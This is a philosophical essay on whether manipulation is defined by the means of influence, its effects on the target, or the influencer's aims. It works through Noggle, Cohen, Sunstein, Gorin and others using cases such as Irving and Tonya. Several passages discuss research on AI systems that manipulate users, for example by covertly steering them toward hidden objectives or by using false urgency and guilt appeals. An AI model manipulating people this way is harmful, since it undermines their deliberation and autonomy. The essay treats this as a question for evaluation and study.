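# Whether manipulation is defined by the means of influence or by its effects on the target

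## What the dispute is about

Manipulation is a way of influencing what another person believes, feels or does. Philosophers usually distinguish it from rational persuasion, which gives the person reasons, and from coercion, which uses threats or force. They disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. Some define manipulation by how the influence works, some by its effect on the person influenced, and some by what the person exerting it cares about. The first philosophical papers on the question appeared only in the 1970s. The question has gained practical importance because companies and governments now have to decide whether AI systems manipulate the people who talk to them.

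The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, March 2026 version) offers a useful test case. Tonya plans to do Y. Irving wants her to do X instead, but his reasons haven't persuaded her and he is unwilling to use force. He might, for example, charm her, nag her, exaggerate the advantages of X, make her feel guilty for preferring Y, make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his, let her know that he will sulk if she does Y, or heighten her fear of something about Y until she changes her mind. People ordinarily call all of these manipulation, though some cases depend on the details. For instance, making Tonya feel guilty about Y may not be manipulative if Y is seriously immoral.

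Suppose Tonya plans to take a job in another city, and Irving, who wants her to stay, plays on her fear of being lonely there. He steers every conversation back to loneliness but says nothing false, and in the end she turns the job down. Whether he manipulated her might depend on why he did it and whether he cared if loneliness was a good reason for her to stay. It might also depend on the conversations themselves, on how they affected her thinking, on whether she would otherwise have gone, or on whether she is worse off for staying.

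### Between persuasion and coercion

Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, offers a simple pair of contrast cases. Cody tells Valerie to hand over her money or her life. Rick, a charity worker, points out the moral reasons she has to help people in need. Both want Valerie's money, and neither is trying to manipulate her: Cody is coercing her and Rick is trying to persuade her rationally. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study from Google DeepMind, spell out the difference. Rational persuasion has open goals and supplies relevant facts and sound reasons, so that it succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. Coercion forcibly restricts the options. (They also use the bare word "persuasion" for any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour, which makes manipulation a kind of persuasion. The contrast that matters here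 is with the rational kind.)

Saying that manipulation lies somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion does not define it. Someone who dresses well for a job interview gives the interviewers no argument and makes no threat, but few people would call that manipulation. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, call the task of telling manipulation apart from related forms of influence the demarcation problem. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, has a good counterexample to the idea that these forms differ in how much pressure they exert, with rational persuasion exerting none, coercion a lot, and manipulation an amount in between. A gang member threatens to beat you up unless you give him your shoes, and a rich man who likes to toy with people offers you a million dollars for them. You may find the offer harder to resist than the threat, yet we would normally call the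 threat coercive and the offer manipulative.

Cohen also observes that the same sentence can fall into any of these categories. "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" can remind a partner of a real consequence, put pressure on him, or intimidate him. That depends on how the two people read each other's seriousness, intentions and vulnerability, which makes manipulation hard to recognise from a transcript.

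### Five links from aim to welfare

An episode like Irving's is easier to analyze as a series of links. The influencer is the person or system that exerts the influence, and the target is the person who receives it.

1. The influencer's aim. Irving wants Tonya to stay, and he may or may not care whether she has good reason to.
2. The message or act. He keeps talking about loneliness.
3. The change in the target's deliberation. Tonya gives loneliness more weight than before, perhaps more than it deserves.
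4. The choice. She turns down the job.
5. The effect on the target's welfare. Her life goes better or worse than it would have gone in the other city.

On an influencer-based account, an influence is manipulative because of the influencer's aim, or the influencer's indifference to whether the target gets good reasons. On a means-based account, it is manipulative because of how the message acts on the target's deliberation. In the most popular version, an influence is manipulative if it bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities, meaning the abilities to assess beliefs, weigh options, revise both in light of new information, and act on the result. An influence bypasses these capacities if it doesn't engage them at all, and subverts them if it engages them in a way that stops them from working properly. On an effect-based account, an influence is manipulative because of its result,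 such as a distorted choice or harm to the target.

Small changes to the story show how these accounts differ. Suppose the company in the other city collapses a month later and Tonya is glad she stayed. If manipulation must leave its target worse off, Irving did not manipulate her, but a means-based theorist has no reason to change the verdict. Now suppose that Irving sincerely thought she would be miserable and raised the subject so often only because he was worried. An influencer-based theorist may conclude that he did not manipulate her. A means-based theorist will still ask whether the repetition kept her from considering everything else she should have.

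Some definitions combine several links in the chain from the influencer's aim to the effect on the target. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four components that a definition might draw on: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. When the influencer is a machine, incentives and intent take the place of the influencer's aim. A system has an incentive to change people if doing so increases its reward in training, and it has intent if it can be understood as planning around how its behaviour affects some objective. Covertness is the degree to which the target is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Harm can come at the end of the chain, but one definition the paper reviews counts bypassed deliberation as itself a harm.

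### Which effect?

"Effect" can mean the change in deliberation, the choice, or the consequences for welfare, and people who argue about whether effects define manipulation do not always mean the same one. Jongepier and Klenk count false beliefs and inappropriate emotions as direct outcomes of manipulation. Indirect outcomes are what people then do, such as voting for the wrong candidate, overpaying, or sitting at a slot machine for hours. By this usage, a change in Tonya's deliberation is already an outcome, but many means-based theorists also use that change to identify the means. The claim that Irving's talk subverts her reasoning is about what the talk does to her.

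Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines acting manipulatively as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. He compares this to moving another person's psychological levers away from their proper settings. In one of his examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat. When it is Gretel's turn, Hansel sulks so that she will treat his preference as more important than it is. Whether the sulk is manipulative depends on the shift in Gretel's priorities that Hansel is trying to bring about, so we could not tell from his outward behavior alone.

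Later writers have classified this definition in different ways. Cohen reads it as a view about outcomes, whereas he takes most talk of bypassing and subverting to be about process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it under trickery. Jongepier and Klenk put it among "norm views", on which manipulation consists in violating some standard. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* treats it as the most significant account centred on the influencer, since the ideals that count are the ones the influencer endorses. I doubt any of these readings is simply a mistake.

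 The definition mentions an aim, a state of mind and a standard all at once.

It is least confusing to call an account effect-based only if it makes the target's resulting choice or welfare decisive, and means-based if it concerns how the message acts on the target's deliberation. This choice of terms doesn't remove the underlying difficulty, because a means-based account in this sense still depends on facts about the target's mind. Preferring means to effects therefore doesn't by itself justify ignoring the target.

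### Trying and succeeding

If Tonya listens to Irving and takes the job anyway, he has still acted manipulatively on Noggle's definition, which requires only an attempt. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also describes attempting to manipulate someone, which means trying to influence their behaviour by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Other definitions require success. Cohen cites one that defines manipulation as "intentionally and successfully influencing someone" by methods that pervert their decision-making, and on that definition Irving has only tried to manipulate Tonya.

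Effect-based accounts can allow for failed attempts at manipulation. I can try to persuade you and fail, even though persuasion involves changing minds. Similarly, an effect-based theorist can hold that Irving attempted to manipulate Tonya if he tried to bring about the relevant effect. The distinction between trying and succeeding matters more for evidence. We can show that Irving tried by looking at him and what he said, but to show that he succeeded we also need to know how Tonya would have thought or chosen without him.

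Todd also distinguishes manipulating someone from being manipulative. Neuroscientists who control a man's desires through a chip in his brain are certainly manipulating him, but it would be odd to call them manipulative, because we normally use that word for a vice in how people deal with each other.

### What it is and why it is wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates an identification question, about which influences are manipulative, from an evaluation question, about when and why manipulation is wrong. In one example, Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in the city, and Irving is an interrogator who plays on her fears to find out where it is. He seems to be manipulating her, but he also seems justified. One common response is that manipulation is pro tanto wrong, meaning that it is wrong in one respect but other considerations may outweigh that wrong.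 On this view, Irving should avoid manipulating Tonya if he could get the location just as well without it. Another response is that manipulation is only presumptively wrong, and that in some settings, such as a feint in sport, it is not wrong at all.

Most philosophers would rather not define manipulation as wrongful influence. Jongepier and Klenk report that the philosopher Allen Wood points out that we use the word to explain what is wrong with things. Saying that social media is bad because it manipulates people seems informative, but it would be much less so if "manipulates" already meant "influences wrongly".

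Harm comes up under both questions, which makes them easy to confuse. Someone can think that harm makes manipulation worse without making harm part of its definition. Akbulut and colleagues keep the questions apart by distinguishing process harm, the wrong done by undermining someone's deliberation, from outcome harm, the damage done by the resulting belief or action. On their view, manipulation always involves process harm, but it causes outcome harm only if the attempt works and the resulting change is bad for the target. So their definition is means-based, even though they care about effects and measure them.

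### Inspecting messages and measuring effects

The dispute may be only a matter of classification for Irving and Tonya, but it is pressing for a developer about to release an AI system to millions of people. The developer can read the system's messages before release, but has to predict their effects on people or run experiments to find out. Akbulut and colleagues give this as a reason to look at process as well as outcome, because testers can reliably record a model's behaviour in advance, while a manipulation attempt succeeds only if a person changes their view.

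Measuring the effect is also harder than comparing people before and after. Carroll and colleagues note that if we treat any significant change from a person's initial state as harm, we will count a news recommender as harmful for keeping its readers informed. It is better to compare those readers with how they would have changed without the recommender, but nobody observes that directly.

Output rules are therefore appealing. They restrict what a system's messages may contain or which techniques they may use, for example by banning invented deadlines, and applying them doesn't require measuring what the messages do to people. Such rules could fully specify non-manipulation, so that all and only non-manipulative influences satisfy them. A developer could then establish that a system does not manipulate anyone just by checking its messages. Or the rules could be a proxy, in which case non-manipulative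 influences would usually satisfy them and manipulative ones usually would not, but there could be exceptions in either direction.

Covertness is an imperfect proxy for manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts that it is a good one, because more covertness will on average mean more manipulation. But a guilt trip can be obvious to its target and still be manipulative, so a rule that only required openness would allow it. A ban on emotional appeals could prohibit too much, since it would rule out graphic warnings about smoking, which are not obviously manipulative.

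Researchers who measure effects also use proxies. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward a hidden objective, but evaluates it by how far users' beliefs shift during a conversation. Because a good argument also shifts beliefs, Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of belief and behaviour change "persuasive efficacy", and treat it as a proxy for outcome harm. Their proxy for process harm is how often messages contain manipulative cues, which are recognisable tactics such as false urgency or appeals to guilt.

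## Definitions by the means of influence

*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes the "bypass or subvert" account as the closest thing philosophers have to a dominant view of manipulation, but goes on to reject it. The account is a family of definitions, because "bypass" and "subvert" can each mean several things. Narrow readings of these words exclude most everyday manipulation, while broad ones would count even smiling at a clerk as manipulation.

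### Bypassing reason altogether

On the most literal reading, an influence is manipulative if it produces behaviour with no input from the target's deliberation. The usual example is the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which "Drink Coke" appears too briefly for viewers to notice and they then buy a Coke without having thought about it. People often imagine hypnosis and conditioning in the same way. Noggle retells a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped toward the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway without ever giving him a reason to stand there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that such techniques are almost certainly much weaker than their reputation, but they would be clear cases of manipulation if they worked as people imagine.

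The philosopher Eric Cave describes a more ordinary way of bypassing deliberation, which he calls motive manipulation. He distinguishes a person's concerns, which she consciously favours, from motives that move her without her awareness. Motive manipulation engages these unconscious motives. Suppose you have grudgingly agreed to see a play. Halfway to the theatre, you trigger your companion's buried compulsion to check the stove. Your companion turns back with you without weighing the play against checking the stove, and you both miss the opening.

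Cave doesn't claim that all manipulation completely bypasses deliberation, and he is right not to. When Irving talks to Tonya about loneliness, she thinks about it and decides to stay. He doesn't completely bypass her deliberation, and he wouldn't if he nagged or sulked instead. If manipulation required complete bypassing, none of these tactics would count as manipulation.

### Hidden influence

A weaker condition is that the target isn't conscious of the influence, even if she deliberates throughout. In 1981 the political theorist Alan Ware suggested that manipulation is covert in that the target either doesn't know or doesn't understand how someone is influencing her. In 2005 Alan Strudler proposed that it is sufficient for manipulation that a chain of events changes someone's behaviour "only because the person is unaware of that chain", but he didn't claim that this is necessary. According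 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an especially influential version comes from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who in 2019 defined manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't consciously aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of".

An influence can meet some of these conditions and not others. A shop might play slow music so that customers will linger, and a customer might linger without noticing why. The influence is covert in Ware's sense, but it meets Strudler's condition only if she would have walked faster had she known. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would also ask how easily she could have found out.

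Defining manipulation as hidden influence fits priming, framing effects and the exploitation of cognitive biases, as well as older kinds of stealth such as misdirection. It also explains why people think manipulation threatens autonomy. If autonomy requires people to reflect critically on what moves them, they can't exercise it over influences they don't notice.

Plenty of manipulation is obvious to its target. A parent whose teenager has asked for a new phone every day for three weeks knows what is going on, and so do most people subjected to a guilt trip or peer pressure. Noggle made the same point about temptation in 1996, noting that a person can know someone is tempting them and still give in.

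Some philosophers have replied that manipulators hide their intentions, though not necessarily their influence. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield holds that they use methods that obscure their intentions and make them deniable. This is true of Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while planning his ruin, but not of the teenager, who plainly intends to get a phone. Whitfield requires only that the denial be plausible, but adolescents pressing a friend to smoke couldn't plausibly deny what they want, and they don't need to. Cohen adds that manipulation can work even when a seducer's intentions are transparent. Covertness therefore seems to be common in manipulation, but not what makes an influence manipulative. These examples don't refute Strudler, who offered covertness only as a sufficient condition, but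 even that condition may be too broad. Interviewers who realised how far a good suit had swayed them might discount it, yet dressing well for an interview isn't usually manipulation.

### Non-rational influence

According to Joseph Raz, coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". On one reading, the manipulator introduces something non-rational into the target's deliberation, and this, rather than a reason, determines what the target decides. Nagging and guilt trips could then count as manipulation, even if the target knows what the manipulator is doing.

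The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several counterexamples to the view that manipulation is simply non-rational influence. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking or of texting while driving can change people's minds without telling them anything new. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks you to imagine how it would feel to be on the other end of your own action, and may be relying on the feeling more than on any fact. Wearing a suit to an interview makes a good impression that has hardly any rational basis, since what a person wears on one occasion is very little evidence of what he is like from day to day.

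Cohen thinks the problem is more general, because ordinary speech depends on non-rational influence. "Go on, do as you said!" can be a command, a plea or a taunt. The speaker's tone and manner help determine which, and they aren't premises in an argument. If influencing people by such means were enough for manipulation, all language would be manipulation.

One reply is to accept that all these influences are manipulative, in a morally neutral sense of the word. But that leaves open which manipulation is objectionable. A better reply is that emotions can themselves be responses to reasons. If you smoke, fear is a sensible reaction to a picture of a diseased lung. This reply avoids condemning every emotional appeal, but we still need to know which appeals are manipulative, and that is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

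### How much deliberation is enough

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) suggests that an attempt to influence people's choices is manipulative to the extent that the influencer fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to their capacity for reflection and deliberation". The word "sufficiently" lets Sunstein limit manipulation to cases where the influencer has in some sense tricked people, or at least hasn't engaged their judgment adequately. Without it, the definition could include a friend who describes a plan in a cheerful voice, or a politician who argues for same-sex marriage by movingly describing the lives of same-sex couples.

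Whether influence is manipulative depends on how much it engages the target's capacity to deliberate, not on whether it is justified. Police officers who bypass a would-be kidnapper's judgment to stop a kidnapping are justifiably manipulating him. The standard is also objective, so the target's own opinion doesn't settle whether the influencer sufficiently engaged that capacity.

Sunstein tests the definition on deliberately difficult cases. In one, officials warn people that unless they do X, their chances of dying from heart disease will triple. The risk for this population would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. "Triple" is accurate, but it will alarm people much more than the two figures would. Sunstein counts the warning as at least mildly manipulative, though he thinks it might be justified if it saved a number of lives.

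In another case, officials who want people to save energy tell them how much they will lose if they don't, instead of how much they will gain if they do. This relies on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Sunstein leans toward saying that this isn't manipulation, because people can still assess the overall effects. But he thinks it reasonable to say that banks manipulated customers when they urged them to "STAY PROTECTED" by signing up for costly overdraft coverage.

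The amount of deliberation may not explain the difference, because the bank's customers could assess the overall effects too. Sunstein points to the self-interest behind such messages, the evident effort to alarm customers and the cost to them, but his definition mentions neither self-interest nor cost. He could say that calling an expensive service "protection" makes its costs harder to see. That may well be true, but it depends on how customers understood the word.

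Defaults are also a difficult case. When workers are enrolled in a retirement plan unless they opt out, many stay in through inertia, without making any decision. Sunstein denies that the officials who choose this default are manipulating anyone, as long as they hide nothing. He argues that life is impossible without defaults of some kind, and that people do opt out of the ones they really dislike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to distrust the appeal to inevitability. If Jones is on a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into someone, he still isn't entitled to bump a rival job candidate out of the door just as it closes.

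Cohen objects that conventions determine how much engagement is sufficient, and that no definition can capture those conventions. Sunstein might not mind, since he says the word "sufficiently" leaves some openness, as it should. But this openness means we need a good sense of which influences are acceptable before we can apply his definition. Sunstein also concedes in a footnote that his definition may leave out some manipulation. Some judgments, such as an immediate liking for a food, are properly automatic. If a friend uses vivid pictures to change such a judgment, the friend might be manipulating you even though the judgment never called for deliberation.

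Sunstein's more recent wording is different. Interviewed by the American Academy of Sciences and Letters about his 2025 book on manipulation, he called manipulation "a form of trickery that fails to treat people with respect", that is, as capable of making reflective choices. The abstract of *Defining Manipulation* (2025) gives nearly the same definition without trickery, adding only that many cases involve trickery or covert influence. *Preventing Theft* (2025), the epilogue to his book, similarly associates trickery with some of the worst cases.

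If trickery is part of the definition, it can't just mean hidden influence, because Sunstein's own example is an obvious guilt trip. He told the interviewer that he had spent 15 years on the book, that he would be terribly sad if people didn't like it, and that he had two children and two dogs and didn't know how he would cope. The newer wording also makes respect central. Whether I respect your capacity to choose depends partly on how I treat you, not only on how much you end up deliberating.

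### Trickery

Other philosophers have tried to specify what kind of trickery manipulation involves. In 1980 Robert Goodin treated manipulation as influence that is deceptive and goes against the presumed will of the people subject to it. Claudia Mills widened the idea from false beliefs to bad reasons. In her view, a manipulator knowingly offers "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound".

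An example from Cohen shows why the wider version is better. You want to go ahead of someone at a photocopier, so you ask to do so "because I have to make some copies". This is true, but it is no reason to let you go first, since everyone in the line has to make copies. Cohen cites research in which it worked just as well as saying that you were in a rush. On his view, you haven't deceived anyone, but you have offered a bad reason as if it were a good one.

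Noggle's 1996 definition is broader still because it also covers manipulators who offer no reasons. It sets ideals for belief, desire and emotion. Ideally, a person's beliefs are true and she attends to the relevant ones. Her desires match what she believes she has most reason to do. Her emotions suit the situation and draw her attention to things only as much as their relevance warrants. Iago undermines several of these ideals at once by getting Othello to treat a misplaced handkerchief as evidence and to feel jealous about an affair that never happened. When Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he is hungry and could turn stones into bread, he says nothing false, but he is trying to make Christ want most what Christ believes he should not do.

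On Noggle's account, whether influence is manipulative depends on the direction in which the influencer is trying to move the target. This helps with the emotional appeals that posed a problem earlier. If you describe starving children vividly so that I will give their suffering the weight you think it deserves, you aren't manipulating me, because you are trying to improve my state of mind. Noggle rejects any definition by a list of manipulative techniques for the same reason. A psychologist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own beliefs is doing therapy, while someone who uses it to pull them out of line is manipulating.

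Cohen thinks influence can be manipulative even when it moves a person in a good direction. Freud thought that a patient in analysis would transfer to the therapist feelings originally directed at a parent, and that the therapist needed this transfer to uncover what the patient was hiding. Cohen thinks a therapist who covertly invites such feelings is plainly manipulating the patient, even if the patient gets better.

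He also argues that manipulators don't need to make anyone's mental states worse. In his example, Daphne wants Gabby to choose D over A, and Gabby is indifferent between them. Daphne persuades her to choose B, waits until moving from B to C seems sensible, and eventually persuades her to move from C to D. Every argument is reasonable, but Daphne has been maneuvering her all along. Noggle could reply that Gabby was missing a relevant fact, Daphne's plan, but it is hard to see why the plan should matter to a choice between two options Gabby likes equally unless we already think it matters whether someone is manipulating her.

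Even when influencers aim to create an unwarranted impression, they may not be manipulating anyone. The interview suit is also a difficult case for Noggle, who has said that such "impression management" may not count as manipulation. Cohen concludes that the standard should be acceptable states of mind, not ideal ones, and that conventions determine what is acceptable. The two also disagree about a cafeteria that puts salad at eye level. Noggle objects that the diners are responding to the salad's position, which has no real bearing on what to eat. Cohen answers that on a short lunch break it is sensible to take the decent food in front of you.

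### Pressure and the Mistake Account

Some manipulation doesn't seem to involve a trick. In Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat the food he has made, and he may mean it. In another example from the paper, Taylor hates drinking but drinks anyway because he feels he must to keep his cheap room in a fraternity house. Klenk, who defines manipulation as a kind of negligence, argues that neither Mark nor the fraternity is trying to give anyone a faulty belief, desire or emotion.

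A pressure account is designed for such cases. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who takes a drug because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. He is unconvinced and could refuse, but refusing would be awkward and difficult. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver distinguished this kind of pressure from coercion. A coercer creates incentives so strong that we couldn't reasonably expect any rational person to resist them, while a manipulator relies on weaker ones.

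Manipulation can't be defined as pressure alone either, because misdirection needn't involve any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most philosophers who discuss manipulative pressure think only that some manipulation works this way. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is part coercion and part deception, but some manipulation seems to involve only pressure and some only deception. We could instead define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Joel Rudinow did this in 1978, though he counted pressure only if the manipulator aims it at a weakness that is supposed to make the target unable to resist. An either-or definition covers more cases than its rivals, but it doesn't explain why we have one word for such different things.

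In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, which means acting against one's own better judgment. He had already described temptation in the 1996 paper as an attempt to make someone's strongest desire depart from her judgment, but he now claims that giving in to pressure is the same sort of failure. His 2025 book develops this idea into the Mistake Account, which defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. If the teenager invents a story about needing a phone for school, the parent's mistake is to believe it. If the teenager just nags, the parent's mistake is to buy a phone while still thinking it a bad idea.

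Cohen doubts the step from pressure to akrasia, and Noggle concedes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that it remains to be seen whether the step will convince people. One worry is that pressure changes the target's options. After three weeks of nagging, a parent might decide that peace at home is worth the price of a phone. Carola might be right to think a bad lunch is better than an injured husband. Neither would be acting against her better judgment, but we would still say that the teenager and Mark were being manipulative.

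Noggle could answer that a threat amounts to coercion when it is bad enough to make giving in the sensible choice. That answer is natural in Mark's case but much less so in the case of the teenager, who has coerced nobody. So the Mistake Account explains pressure well when people give in and regret it at once, but less well when they reasonably decide to give in to end the pressure.

Noggle and Cohen are continuing the argument in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*. The journal's *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* (2026) lists a paper in which Noggle discusses the four main elements of the Mistake Account. Each also replies to the other. The editors, Gabriel De Marco and Ben Davies, scheduled the exchange for September 2026 and comments from four other philosophers for March 2027. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen (2026) argues that manipulation is not bad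 at its core, because so much of it helps people get along. This dispute about moral status also bears on how manipulation is defined. Cohen thinks that using a little charm to put a nervous guest at ease can be manipulation, so Noggle has to either identify a mistake the guest has made or deny that the charm is manipulation.

### Mistaken by whose standard?

Suppose a racist sincerely believes that a group of people is dangerous and tries to make you afraid of them. The fear would be unfounded, but he thinks you ought to feel it. Is he manipulating you?

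Noggle argued in 1996 that the racist is not manipulating you, because he is trying to move you toward the ideals he accepts for you, and those are the ideals that count. We can condemn him for his racism instead. Noggle's main argument is an analogy with lying, which depends on whether the speaker believes what he says, not on whether it is true. Noggle also thinks that people should be able to know when they are breaking a norm against manipulation. They often can't know what is true or appropriate, but they can know what they think. And he doubts that anyone can formulate objective ideals for relevance and emotion.

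Mills takes the same side, since her manipulator knows that the reasons are bad. So does the political theorist Keith Dowding, whose conditions for democratic persuasion rule out appealing to reasons the persuader doesn't accept or emotions the persuader doesn't share. Jason Hanna disagrees. He thinks manipulation depends on whether the mental state or reason is in fact faulty, so the racist can be manipulative despite being sincere.

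The standards also differ when a dishonest influencer is accidentally right. Suppose a man makes up a rumour that a company is failing, to scare you into selling him your shares, and the company really is failing. He thinks he is leading you astray, but your belief is true and your fear fits the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Sunstein with Hanna, although in 2015 Sunstein draws a contrast with what the chooser thinks, not with what the influencer thinks. Anne Barnhill suggests that we use the word "manipulation" inconsistently, sometimes with one standard and sometimes with the other.

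That seems right, perhaps because we have different reasons for asking whether someone was manipulated. Noggle's standard suits us when we are deciding whether to blame someone. But a person who has just sold her house out of baseless fear wants to know whether her decision was sound, and the sincerity of the man who frightened her doesn't answer that question.

### Worsened response to reasons

Hanna combines two of the ideas above. He suggests that at least some manipulation involves intentionally using non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". A graphic warning that helps smokers take a real danger seriously isn't this kind of manipulation. Gorin has proposed that a manipulator deliberately fails to track reasons, which is possible without bypassing or subverting anyone's rationality.

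On Massimo Renzo's more elaborate version, manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons for action, in order to make them fall short. They use the target's capacity for practical reasoning against her rather than bypassing it. People can fall short by failing to do what they have reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. Irving could therefore manipulate Tonya into doing the right thing for the wrong reason. This would happen if staying really is best for her because her family needs her, but she stays because he has inflated her fear of loneliness.

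These accounts are much like the trickery account, since a false belief or unsuitable emotion will tend to make people respond badly to their reasons. (Noggle suggests that he could restate the Mistake Account in terms of tracking reasons.) But it is unclear which reasons count. Suppose that the company offering Tonya a job is about to collapse and nobody knows it. In one sense she has an excellent reason to stay, and Irving's scaremongering brings her closer to doing what she has most reason to do. In another sense she has no such reason, because nothing she knows counts against the company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there are many other notions of reason, including procedural, moral and prudential ones, and that such accounts are hard to assess until someone chooses among these notions.

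### Reading the condition off the message

The message alone is often not enough to show whether an influence meets these definitions. In the case of complete bypassing, you can measure how long an image stays on a screen, but whether people consciously see it depends on the viewers. Noggle notes that the Skinner example depends on its being a real case of conditioning. If Skinner had instead come to believe that his lecture was clearer from near the door, he would have been acting on a reason, however silly, though his students would have behaved in exactly the same way. Cave's unconscious motives are harder still to check, since a remark about the stove is harmless to anyone without the compulsion.

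Hidden influence looks more promising because you can see whether a message contains a disclosure, though not whether the target read or understood it. To apply Strudler's condition, you would also need to know whether the influence would have worked if the target had read and understood it. With non-rational influence, you can easily tell that an advertisement contains music or a frightening picture, but not whether these perverted anyone's decision or helped them appreciate a fact they already knew, which is much harder to tell.

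Sunstein's heart disease warning comes closest to being manipulative from its wording alone, since anyone can see that it leaves out the original risk. But a cardiologist who already knows that the risk is 1 in 100,000 could work out the new risk from the same sentence. On Mills's account, too, you can often tell that an argument is bad by reading it and checking the facts, but not that the person who made it knew it was bad.

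On Noggle's 1996 account, the facts we need in order to identify manipulation are mostly about the influencer. To know whether Smith is manipulating Jones by making him angry, he says, we need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and how Smith expects to change that. Jones's actual state of mind is irrelevant. The Mistake Account also requires facts about the target's state of mind. Anyone may be able to see the threat in a message, but to find out whether the target gave in akratically, we need to know what she thought it best to do. Hanna and Renzo require a comparison between how she responded to her reasons and how she would have responded otherwise.

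A rule about messages can be useful even when the definition behind it concerns people's minds. If officials had to state the original risk whenever they said a risk would triple, they couldn't have issued the heart disease warning as written, and nobody would have had to study its readers to enforce the rule. But the rule makes sense only because most readers don't know the original risk and would decide differently if they did.

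## Manipulation with good reasons, and definitions by the influencer's aims

Gorin argues that people can and do manipulate others by giving them good reasons and letting them think. He therefore rejects the view that manipulation always bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities, which he named the "Bypass or Subvert View". He suspects that the view appeals to people partly because of a moral assumption. We think of manipulation as wrong and of rational persuasion as harmless or even admirable, so we conclude that rational persuasion can't be manipulative.

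### Gorin's argument

The view is about all manipulation, so one case that neither bypasses nor subverts anyone's rational capacities would refute it. But its defenders can always adopt a broader reading of "bypass" or "subvert". Gorin considers these readings from the strictest to the broadest, introducing new cases along the way.

On the strictest reading, the target's reasoning plays no part in what she does. This fits some extreme examples, such as Alfred Mele's story of a dean who wants a professor, Beth, to work harder and hires psychologists to brainwash her into having different values. It doesn't fit Gorin's case Election. Jones is running for president and needs the votes of religious conservatives, so he quotes Scripture at his rallies, although he strongly doubts that God exists. The voters infer that he is like them and vote for him. Jones is counting on that inference and wouldn't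 quote Scripture if he thought they couldn't make it. So manipulation can work through people's reasoning. But Election doesn't show that it can leave their reasoning unharmed, since these voters would probably have chosen differently if they had known more.

A defender can therefore drop "bypass" and rely on "subvert". Perhaps manipulators put people in a state of mind that keeps them from reasoning properly or acting on their conclusions. Officials do this if they use a compliant press to frighten the public before introducing a security bill that strengthens their hold on power.

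Gorin answers with a case called Futile Treatment. Ms. Jackson is ninety and has at most six months to live. She wants an expensive treatment for an ailment that isn't life-threatening. Her doctor has already decided that scarce resources should go to someone else, but he doesn't want to hurt her by saying so. He could tell her that 90 per cent of patients survive the treatment. Instead he tells her, also truthfully, that 10 per cent do not, and she "refuses" it as too risky. The two figures carry the same information. The doctor has only exploited a bias she already had, without causing any panic or compulsion.

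Ms. Jackson also wrongly believes that the decision is hers, and the doctor's pretence that it is might explain some of our sense that he is manipulating her. But he would still seem to be manipulating her if he had really left the decision to her and picked the 10 per cent figure to put her off.

To cover Ms. Jackson's case, a defender could say that a manipulator stops the target's rational capacities from doing their job, whoever is responsible for the weakness. Suppose their job is to help people achieve their own ends, given their beliefs and values. Ms. Jackson wanted every treatment she could get, and the doctor's choice of figure led her away from that. Gorin gives two cases against this reading. In the first, a severely depressed patient can't bring herself to make a decision that fits her own considered judgment, and her doctor frames the options so that she makes it. The framing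 helps her rational capacities do their job. Gorin thinks this is manipulation but not even pro tanto wrong, because she isn't responding well to reasons and the doctor is steering her toward something she has good reason to do by her own standards.

The second is Lucrative Suicide. Jacques believes in God. He also believes that life without God would be meaningless and that he would have no reason to go on living a meaningless life. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, finds the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques reflects on them, accepts them and kills himself. James hasn't clouded Jacques's judgment or exploited a bias, and Jacques's choice is rational given his beliefs. So a person can reason well from his own beliefs and values while someone manipulates him.

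But perhaps Jacques's beliefs about meaning were wrong and he had no good reason to die. On the broadest reading, our rational capacities are meant to guide us toward whatever we really have reason to do, whether or not we recognise it, so in that case James did subvert Jacques's. Mills's account of manipulation as bad reasons disguised as good ones nearly covers this case, but James never presented God's non-existence as a good reason for suicide; Jacques already thought it was one. Gorin suggests amending her account to include people who exploit a mistake the target is already making.

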